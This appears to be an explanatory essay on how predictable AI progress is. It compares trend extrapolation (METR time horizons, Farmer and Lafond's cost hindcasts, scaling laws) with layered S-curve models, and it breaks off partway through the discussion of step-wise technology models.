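# How predictable technological progress is, and how to forecast AI's next milestone

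## What can be predicted about a technology, and what a story of its future requires

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what a technology will do and when. Forecasters extend past trends, survey experts, build mathematical models and write scenarios. They disagree about how much these methods can predict. Some lay out the future of artificial intelligence as a sequence of dated events, while others think forecasters can offer at most a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

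Extending a trend line is the part of forecasting with a decent record. If progress on some measure has followed a straight line for many years, a forecaster who bets that the line will continue for another year or two will often be right. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of such AI, accepts this but argues that the line doesn't show what a future model will be able to do. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, is easy to plot and project, but nobody knows how well a model with a given future perplexity will play chess until people build it and let it play.

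Someone forecasting AI may claim to know the rate of progress on a measure, what a given value of that measure means in practice, the order in which milestones will come, how people will reach them, or when they will arrive. (A milestone is a stated achievement that anyone can verify, such as a given score on a given test.) A forecaster can be right about one of these claims and badly wrong about another. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 by projecting when computers would match an estimate of the human brain's processing power. His projection of processing power was almost exactly right, according to *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the case, but he was wrong about what that much processing power would mean.

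A story of the future has to get all five right, whereas a trend forecast needs only the rate. Scenarios such as AI 2027 are full of sentences like this invented one: "In the spring of 2029 a laboratory finds a way for its models to go on learning after release, and by autumn they run month-long research projects alone." The sentence gives two dates, a method and an order, and it assumes a rate of progress and a view of what "month-long" amounts to inside a working laboratory. If its writer is 80% sure of each of the five, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that the whole sentence comes true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, and a full scenario has dozens of such sentences.

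### From a measure to an ability

Perplexity measures how uncertain a large language model is about the next fragment of text. The model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next fragment over and over across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the parameters to make the right continuation more probable. The average error is called the loss, and perplexity is the same quantity in another form. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments.

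Loss falls very regularly as developers add parameters and data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common formula for this regularity, known as a scaling law, which with simplified symbols reads

L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

where L is the loss, p the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from training runs. E is the part of the loss that no increase in size or data removes.

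The formula gives a loss for a model that nobody has yet trained. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that what the model will be able to do is harder to predict. Its clearest example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family of models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The jump could not be foreseen from the loss, because any one task is a small part of what a model has learned to predict, and performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

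Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance worsened with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed no usable trend. Changing the text used to compute perplexity could even reverse which of two training collections looked better. However, Owen (2024), cited in *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), found that scores on two broad test collections, BBH and MMLU, were predictable enough to fit with a curve. The two results are compatible if averages over many questions are more predictable than single skills, as the weather comparison would suggest.

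A more recent finding narrows the argument. Models trained on the same text have equal abilities if their perplexity is equal, whatever their size or internal design. Lourie and colleagues rely on this result in their 2026 paper, and add that the abilities may still be hard to predict. So each level of perplexity may well correspond to a level of chess ability, at least for models trained on the same text, but nobody can tell how well a model would play at a perplexity that no model has yet reached.

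Developers now also train models further after pretraining, and much of this training teaches them to reason step by step. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, a program checks the answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the resulting "reasoning models" as systems that generate and compare several outcomes before settling on an answer. The same report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A chart of pretraining loss doesn't show these gains because they come after pretraining.

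### What a time horizon measures

Partly for this reason, forecasters have turned to measures that lie closer to useful work. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time (or 80% of the time, where stated). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

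P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) the model's chance of success and b the steepness with which success falls off on longer tasks. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers, and is therefore not an independent measurement.

The name is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the system usually finishes them much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A series of a thousand one-hour problems still counts as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand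 people could split them up.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the leading models had a horizon of about a working week by November 2026. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns against concluding from such a horizon that AI can do a week of anyone's job. Horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI takes over, because the remaining failures may be more complex and each require more human labor.

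Using data from inside AI companies, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolation from benchmarks had implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work arises because METR's testers were new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the code might be as much as ten times faster. The length of task that AI systems can handle also depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts success on tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that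 involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users, a difference that no single time horizon could show.

METR has itself tested the limits of what its measure covers. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The contrast with coding fits the way reasoning models learn, since reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer.

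Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because its tasks involve no other people, few scarce resources and little penalty for mistakes. That seems too strong, since AI has also improved on OpenAI's messier tasks. The direction of METR's trend carries over to those tasks, but the task lengths it shows do not, and nobody could have worked out Naam's 16 minutes from the chart.

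### Order, method and dates

A forecaster who ranked AI milestones by how hard they are for people would have put many of them in the wrong order. AI systems reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions while still failing at some seemingly simple tasks, according to the 2026 report quoted in *AI Safety*.

Someone can predict the rate of progress correctly without knowing which method will produce it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in December 2024. A tenfold rise in 21 months is a doubling about every six months, close to METR's long-run trend. In hindsight, someone extending that trend could have roughly predicted o1's horizon without knowing that it would come from training for reasoning. Even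 after the method arrived, people who followed the field closely were unsure about it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, written by the International AI Safety Report team and published by Transformer, describes reasoning models as still a recent development with uncertain implications when the report's first edition came out in January 2025.

Dates are harder still. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Fusion power has stayed twenty years away for half a century. From such cases MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* concludes that scientists have done much better at judging whether a technology is feasible, and what it will be like, than at saying when the breakthrough will come. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

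A trend gives a date for a milestone when the chart measures that milestone directly. METR's original projection had the time horizon reaching one month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. Dating any other milestone requires further assumptions, and the result can depend on just one of them. METR points to a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, in which the predicted arrival of an automated programmer ranges from 2028 to 2050 depending on a single parameter for how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes.

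For this reason, careful forecasters give a probability distribution over dates instead of a single year. A forecaster might put 10% on a milestone arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by 2034 and 85% by 2060, which leaves 15% for later or not at all. The median here is 2034, the year by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Newspapers tend to print only the median, which leaves out most of the forecast.

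Median forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which requires employers to put such machines to work. Different framings of the same question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

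Stated probabilities are judged by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five occurs. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* notes that this happened in July of that year. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in 43 events given that probability will happen. Distinguishing bad luck from bad judgment requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks these for advanced AI.

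### Three meanings of "linear"

People often call the belief in steady progress the linear view, which causes confusion because "linear" has three senses. It can describe a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten to twenty. Such a line represents exponential growth, which would curve steeply upward on an ordinary chart. Progress can also be called linear if its milestones follow one another in a fixed order. Finally, historians of technology use the word for the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to development and development leads to a product. Critics have long found that model crude. In 1985, the engineer Stephen Kline proposed an alternative that starts from an unmet market need and has feedback between all the stages.

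A person can accept one kind of linearity and reject the others. For example, METR's line could stay straight for years while milestones arrived in an order nobody expected. From here on, "linear" means a straight line on a logarithmic chart unless stated otherwise, and "the trend model" is the view that progress on a measure continues along such a line.

Its main alternative, the layered model, starts from the S-curve, which rises exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The model treats progress as the combined effect of successive technologies, or layers, such as large-scale pretraining and training for step-by-step reasoning. Each layer follows its own S-curve and builds on the previous layer.

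## Progress as one steady trend

We can test the trend model on historical data. If progress on a measure continues at a steady rate, extending the line from a past date should come close to what happened later. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this test to the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and Japanese beer. The forecasts were accurate enough to be useful, though their errors grew quickly the further ahead they went. AI has a much shorter record, and METR has had to rebuild its measure as models became too capable for it.

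### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond start from Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, so the logarithm of the cost follows a straight line. Actual costs wander off any such line. One way to handle this is to treat the line as fixed and assume that costs return to it after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that each year's change starts from wherever the cost now stands:

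y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. With a drift of −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% in an average year. If a shortage then raises the cost by 30%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 30%, because the model has no term that returns the cost to its old path. Since shocks accumulate in this way, forecasts further into the future are less certain, even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

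Most of the data came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Dropping them somewhat favors the trend model, because an early forecaster of nuclear power could not have known to exclude it. The remaining 53 technologies improved at very different rates. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.84 a year for DNA sequencing, 0.50 for transistors, 0.10 for solar modules and 0.02 for milk.

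The test was a hindcast, a forecast made from a past date using only the data up to that date. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond averaged the m most recent yearly changes in cost to estimate the drift. They extended that trend τ years ahead and compared the result with the actual cost, then moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated the process. With m = 5 and forecasts of up to 20 years, they made 6,391 comparisons.

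A 10% miss is large for milk and trivial for transistors, so they divided each error by that technology's estimated K before pooling. In these units, the model predicts that

average squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket comes from the shocks that pile up between the forecast and its target date. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. An error in the slope adds more to the forecast error the further the forecaster extends the trend, and a longer record makes the slope more accurate. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back, a wrong slope adds more error than future shocks do. The fraction in front allows for error in the estimate of K. It equals 2 when m is 5 and is close to 1 for long records. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 200 for one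 20 years ahead. The square roots of these values give the typical error, which grows from about 1.5 to about 14 times K.

The real errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This appears to be because shocks in neighboring years tend to point in the same direction, while the simple model assumes they are independent. Farmer and Lafond added a number for how much of each shock carries over into the next year, and used the same number for all technologies. After this correction, the rescaled errors from all technologies and all distances fell close to a single bell-shaped distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the record of many technologies to judge how wrong a forecast for one of them is likely to be.

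That result is a little less independent than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose the carry-over number, 0.63, to match the size of the errors. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, and with that value the predicted distribution failed their statistical tests. They attribute the difference partly to how short the series are. In the longest-range forecasts, costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted.

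Longer records improved the forecasts. When Farmer and Lafond raised the record length, m, from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would if drifts never changed. Some drifts did change, and the errors include the effects, but the changes were too small or too rare to ruin the method.

### The price of solar modules

In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly price changes. For 2030, τ is 17, so the median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15.

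The formula also gives the forecast's uncertainty. The sum τ + τ²/m is 17 + 8.8, or 25.8, and multiplying its square root by K gives a standard deviation of 0.76 on the logarithmic scale. Allowing for shocks that carry over raises this to about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8 in price. Under the model, the price has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between $0.05 and $0.42, and a 95% chance of falling between $0.02 and $1.18.

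After 33 years of steady price decline, Farmer and Lafond still put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. The 2013 price is 1.7 above the median forecast on the logarithmic scale, or 1.65 standard deviations, and about 5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Without the correction for correlation between shocks, the estimate would have been about 1%.

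The same method can compare two technologies. Suppose a competitor cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price stayed flat on average. If solar's price falls by 10% a year, it takes about 11 years to reach a third of its 2013 level, so in about 2024 the two technologies are equally likely to be cheaper.

### Production and expert judgment

An older approach replaces the calendar with production. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Economists call the resulting line an experience curve:

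cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by about 20%. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, cost falls at the rate w × g per year, which is Moore's law again. This makes the two laws hard to tell apart in historical data. Farmer and Lafond cite a 2013 comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues in which the two laws forecast about equally well.

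The laws give different cost forecasts when production stops growing at its usual pace. Under Wright's law, a government could make solar power cheaper sooner by buying more of it, while under a strict reading of Moore's law the purchases would make no difference. Using Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, and Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production departs from its exponential trend more readily than cost does.

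Most technological forecasts come from experts rather than from either law. Farmer and Lafond report that, for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. In one study of solar power, individual experts gave ranges for the cost of electricity that seemed narrow compared with the model's range for the cost of modules. In another, the experts' probabilities that modules would cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2030 were broadly similar to the model's probability of about 75%. These cases are too few to show which method is more accurate. The model's advantage is that thousands of hindcasts show how large its errors usually are, and few experts have a comparable record. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods.

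### METR's doubling times

Applying the trend model to AI requires a measure that can keep rising for years. Most benchmarks are unsuitable because their scores stop at 100%, and nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the systems of 2035, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take humans. The first version, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), covered six years of models, from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

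In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version. It has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and re-estimates the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line begins. If the horizon is h now and doubles every D days, it will be h × 2^(t/D) after t days. The table applies this formula to a horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

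| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | about 196 days | about 44 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | about 83 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | about 206 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the lowest forecast is just over one week and the highest just over five. All three forecasts use the same data and the same straight-line assumption.

Choosing a starting year for METR's series is similar to choosing m, the length of the record used to estimate the trend. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with the longest record, which would favor the doubling time of 196 days. A shorter record is better if the underlying rate has really changed, as it may have when developers began training models to reason. Six or seven years of data are too few to show which is better here. An S-curve would also fit the data, since its early phase looks almost the same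 as a straight line.

Farmer and Lafond's data also roughly indicate the uncertainty. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. Even at its slowest estimated rate, METR's horizon grows by 1.3 a year on the logarithmic scale, faster than any of the 53 technologies. If the same relation held for AI, K would be about 1. A one-year forecast from six years of data would then have a typical error of a factor of about three, which turns the 44 hours in the table into a range from 15 to 130. This range is only a rough guide, because the relation comes from data on costs and is extrapolated beyond them. Still, it suggests that the gap between a forecast of 44 hours and a measurement of 83 would be only weak evidence against the trend model.

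### The limits of the measurement

The starting figure of 12 hours is itself very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or almost two years of progress at the slowest rate in the table.

The main cause is a shortage of hard tasks. Locating a model's 50% point requires both easier and harder tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. METR has also had to guess the human time for the longest tasks more often than it has measured it. Witkin adds that the measured times came from a small, unrepresentative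 sample of people drawn from METR's own circle.

In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its statistical model, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. This is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress, so it matters much less than the shortage of hard tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Every forecast in the table is above that limit, so METR could not have checked any of them without a new set of tasks.

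Some forecasters estimate longer horizons from other scores. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and about five points on it have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. This is another extrapolation, since it assumes that the relation between index and horizon continues past the point where METR could measure it.

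Kinniment and colleagues measured the working-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models with the longer tasks in their November update. Faisal puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days. OpenAI released Astra in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 for Astra is one doubling every four months, closest to the 131-day rate in the table. The two estimates come from different task sets, and the 12-hour estimate has a very wide interval, so they can't rule out the faster or the slower rate.

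Cotra's forecast is a cleaner test because she published it in advance. In January 2026 the longest horizon on record was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, and a horizon of a working week by November is near the top of her range with a month to go. Even a well-calibrated forecaster should see one outcome in five land that high. The long-run trend still did fairly well. It was too low by about a factor of two, which is within the error expected from Farmer and Lafond's data.

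### Whether the slope is steady

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the trend has steepened. METR investigated whether the company's use of AI in its own research was speeding up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's models improved on a capability index about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Researchers estimate that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

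The case for a lasting acceleration rests on internal models that the public can't use, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

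Naam also attributes part of Anthropic's speed to catching up with competitors. For much of the rest, he points to a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain it. Their finding resembles Wright's law. If capability depends on how much companies put into research, a chart of capability over time stays straight only while those inputs keep growing at the same rate.

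A single trend is also harder to find when the measure moves from benchmarks to real work. On METR's benchmark, the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates. OpenAI measured success on its own research tasks, and between March and October 2026 it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through these percentages, with each group placed at its middle length, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon from the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

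The calculation is rough, especially for the 80% figures, which lie well below the shortest tasks in the data. But those figures agree with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more dependable on short ones. A company that needs reliable work would see a much flatter trend than one that can discard half the attempts.

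### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, that extrapolating trends is often the better way to forecast the rate of progress on tasks AI already performs with some minimal competence, but that it works badly for tasks AI can't do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from the second group, so he thinks forecasters who rely on extrapolation will badly underestimate what is coming.

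Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of current AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do a job only if a programmer could specify the procedure in advance. Neural networks then learned tasks for which nobody had written a procedure. Later in the decade, when the leading systems mainly classified and predicted, a popular book described AI as cheap prediction. Systems that write text and make images followed. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering.

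Even a careful calculation can rest on the same assumption. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the figure from four inputs. About 20% of tasks are exposed to automation, and automating them would be profitable in 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Labor makes up half the cost of these tasks, so a 30% saving on labor lowers their total cost by 15% and raises productivity on them by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's result. Erdil considers this reasonable for language models that only improve at what they already do. But the 20% is based on the abilities of current systems, and if AI came to handle three times as many tasks, the estimate would triple.

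METR's series is a partial counterexample to Erdil's boundary. The 80% horizon was a few seconds in early 2020 and had reached four hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. No system in 2020 could do a four-hour programming task, yet a single straight line on METR's chart runs from 2020 to 2026. Extrapolation can therefore reach tasks beyond current ability when they are longer versions of tasks that AI already does. However, METR published the chart only in 2025, so most of the line describes past results, and only the last year and a half is a forecast.

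Erdil's boundary is better supported between different kinds of work. In the November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from a success rate of zero, and the steady rise in programming horizons offers little help, because no machine can check answers of this kind.

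For such tasks Erdil would estimate the resources that a solution requires, with the human brain as proof that one exists. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 over 30 years of life. Developers already have access to that much computation, so they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that its search used less than 10^45 operations. Developers have already used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30. Erdil assumes that their search will require a total somewhere between that amount and 10^45, with every power of ten equally likely. He expects cumulative computation to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten and give a chance of roughly 16% to 20% of finding the algorithm by then. He halves that to account for doubts about the model and gets a 10%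 chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The weak point is the upper limit, which can't be determined from past progress. If the search needed at most 10^35 operations and developers had already spent 10^30, the same thousandfold growth would give a 60% probability before any discount. Moravec used the same kind of reasoning in his forecast for 2010, but wrongly assumed that the brain's processing power would be enough. Erdil's version includes the missing algorithm, but his probability depends almost entirely on a guess about how hard that algorithm is to find.

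## Progress as layers of successive technologies

In the layered model, discoveries like Erdil's missing learning algorithm keep a trend going. Each layer follows an S-curve, which steepens until its inflection point and then flattens. Overall progress continues if another layer is rising by the time the curve levels off. A forecaster who holds this view can accept every data point on METR's chart and still expect progress to slow if the next layer is late.

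### The airspeed record

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the idea with the airspeed record (a sigmoid is an S-curve). As Alexander understands it, propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved until they reached their limits, and then a better technology took over. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything faster.

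The official figures fit this fairly well. Between 1906 and 1939 propeller aircraft raised the airspeed record from 41 to 755 km/h, doubling it about every eight years. Piston-engined aircraft have hardly got faster since. In 2017 a modified P-51 fighter reached 855 km/h, only 13% faster than the Messerschmitt that set the 1939 record. Jets raised the record from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling it every 16 or 17 years. The SR-71, whose turbojets worked partly as ramjets at high speed, set the 1976 record and still holds it 50 years later.

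The comparison with AI is loose in one respect, because jets replaced propellers, whereas training for reasoning builds on pretraining and would be useless without it. The plateau also depends on which aircraft are counted. The record covers only crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines, and the rocket-powered X-15 had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967.

### Multiplying S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the layered model a mathematical form. They represent each layer by the logistic curve

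σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals exactly one half at its inflection point, x = 0. The layers multiply one another. With k layers whose inflections come α units of time apart, performance at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so the growth rates of the layers' logarithms add up. Each layer's rate is 1 − σ, which stays near 1 until shortly before the inflection and then drops to 0. The growth rate of the whole is therefore roughly the number of layers that have not yet saturated.

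Suppose there are three layers, with inflections at times 10, 20 and 30.

| Time | Layers still rising | Growth rate of the logarithm | Time needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.01 | no further doubling |

On a logarithmic chart, this looks like three straight segments, each flatter than the one before, and then a horizontal line. A forecaster at time 5 would see a perfect exponential. Extending it to time 15 would give a forecast about 150 times too high, because one of the three layers saturates in between. Growth could stay at 3 only if a new layer started rising whenever an old one leveled off.

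Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of layers and any spacing of at least 2. Before time 0, performance stays within a factor of five of the exponential e^(kx), multiplied by a constant. After the last inflection it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is approximately

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The logarithm of this expression grows at the rate k − x/α, which falls steadily from k to 0. Progress therefore slows throughout the middle period, well before the last layer saturates.

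In the theorem, every layer contributes from the start. In the example, the third layer is already growing at full speed at time 5, even though its inflection is 25 units away. For AI, this would mean that training for reasoning was already multiplying performance in 2019, five years before OpenAI released a model trained that way. Growth in the theorem is also fastest at the beginning, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024.

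For their analysis of real data, Ge and colleagues use a formula in which reasoning switches on when it appears:

horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are both S-curves that depend on a model's release date, and c and g are constants. For a model without reasoning training, reasoning is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and leaves the base performance unchanged. As reasoning rises from 0 to 1, the bracket rises from 1 to 1 + g.

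This version behaves quite differently from the theorem. If g is 1,000, a layer eventually multiplies performance by about a thousand. It adds close to 1 to the growth rate for about seven units of time and almost nothing before or after. The growth rate of each bracket is σ(x + ln(1 + g)) − σ(x). If a similar layer arrives every 6.9 units, which is the natural logarithm of 1 + g, the terms of neighboring layers cancel, leaving a constant growth rate of 1 with no bends.

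Layers can therefore produce a perfectly straight line if they arrive on time and are equally large. The trend model and the layered model then describe the same past, so curve fitting cannot distinguish them.

### Steps in older technologies

One way to judge the layered model is to check whether older technologies improved smoothly. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) cites an early test by Sood and Tellis (2005), who followed 14 technologies from four markets. The technologies' performance looked more like a staircase than a single S-curve, with long stretches of little improvement between the steps.

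Sood and Tellis, with two colleagues, later turned the staircase into a forecasting method. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracks the best performance of any product on sale in fields such as lighting, computer memory and car batteries, and counts every improvement as a step. Its model, Step And Wait, uses a technology's own history and the histories of the others to estimate the size of the next step and the time until it comes. On average, incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years, while magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months.

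To test Step And Wait, they withheld the last five years of data for 25 technologies and tried to predict them. Its median error was 0.13, compared with 0.30 for an exponential curve and 0.31 for a logistic S-curve, when all three used extra information such as the number of competing technologies. It was the most accurate method, or tied for most accurate, on 10 of the 25 technologies.

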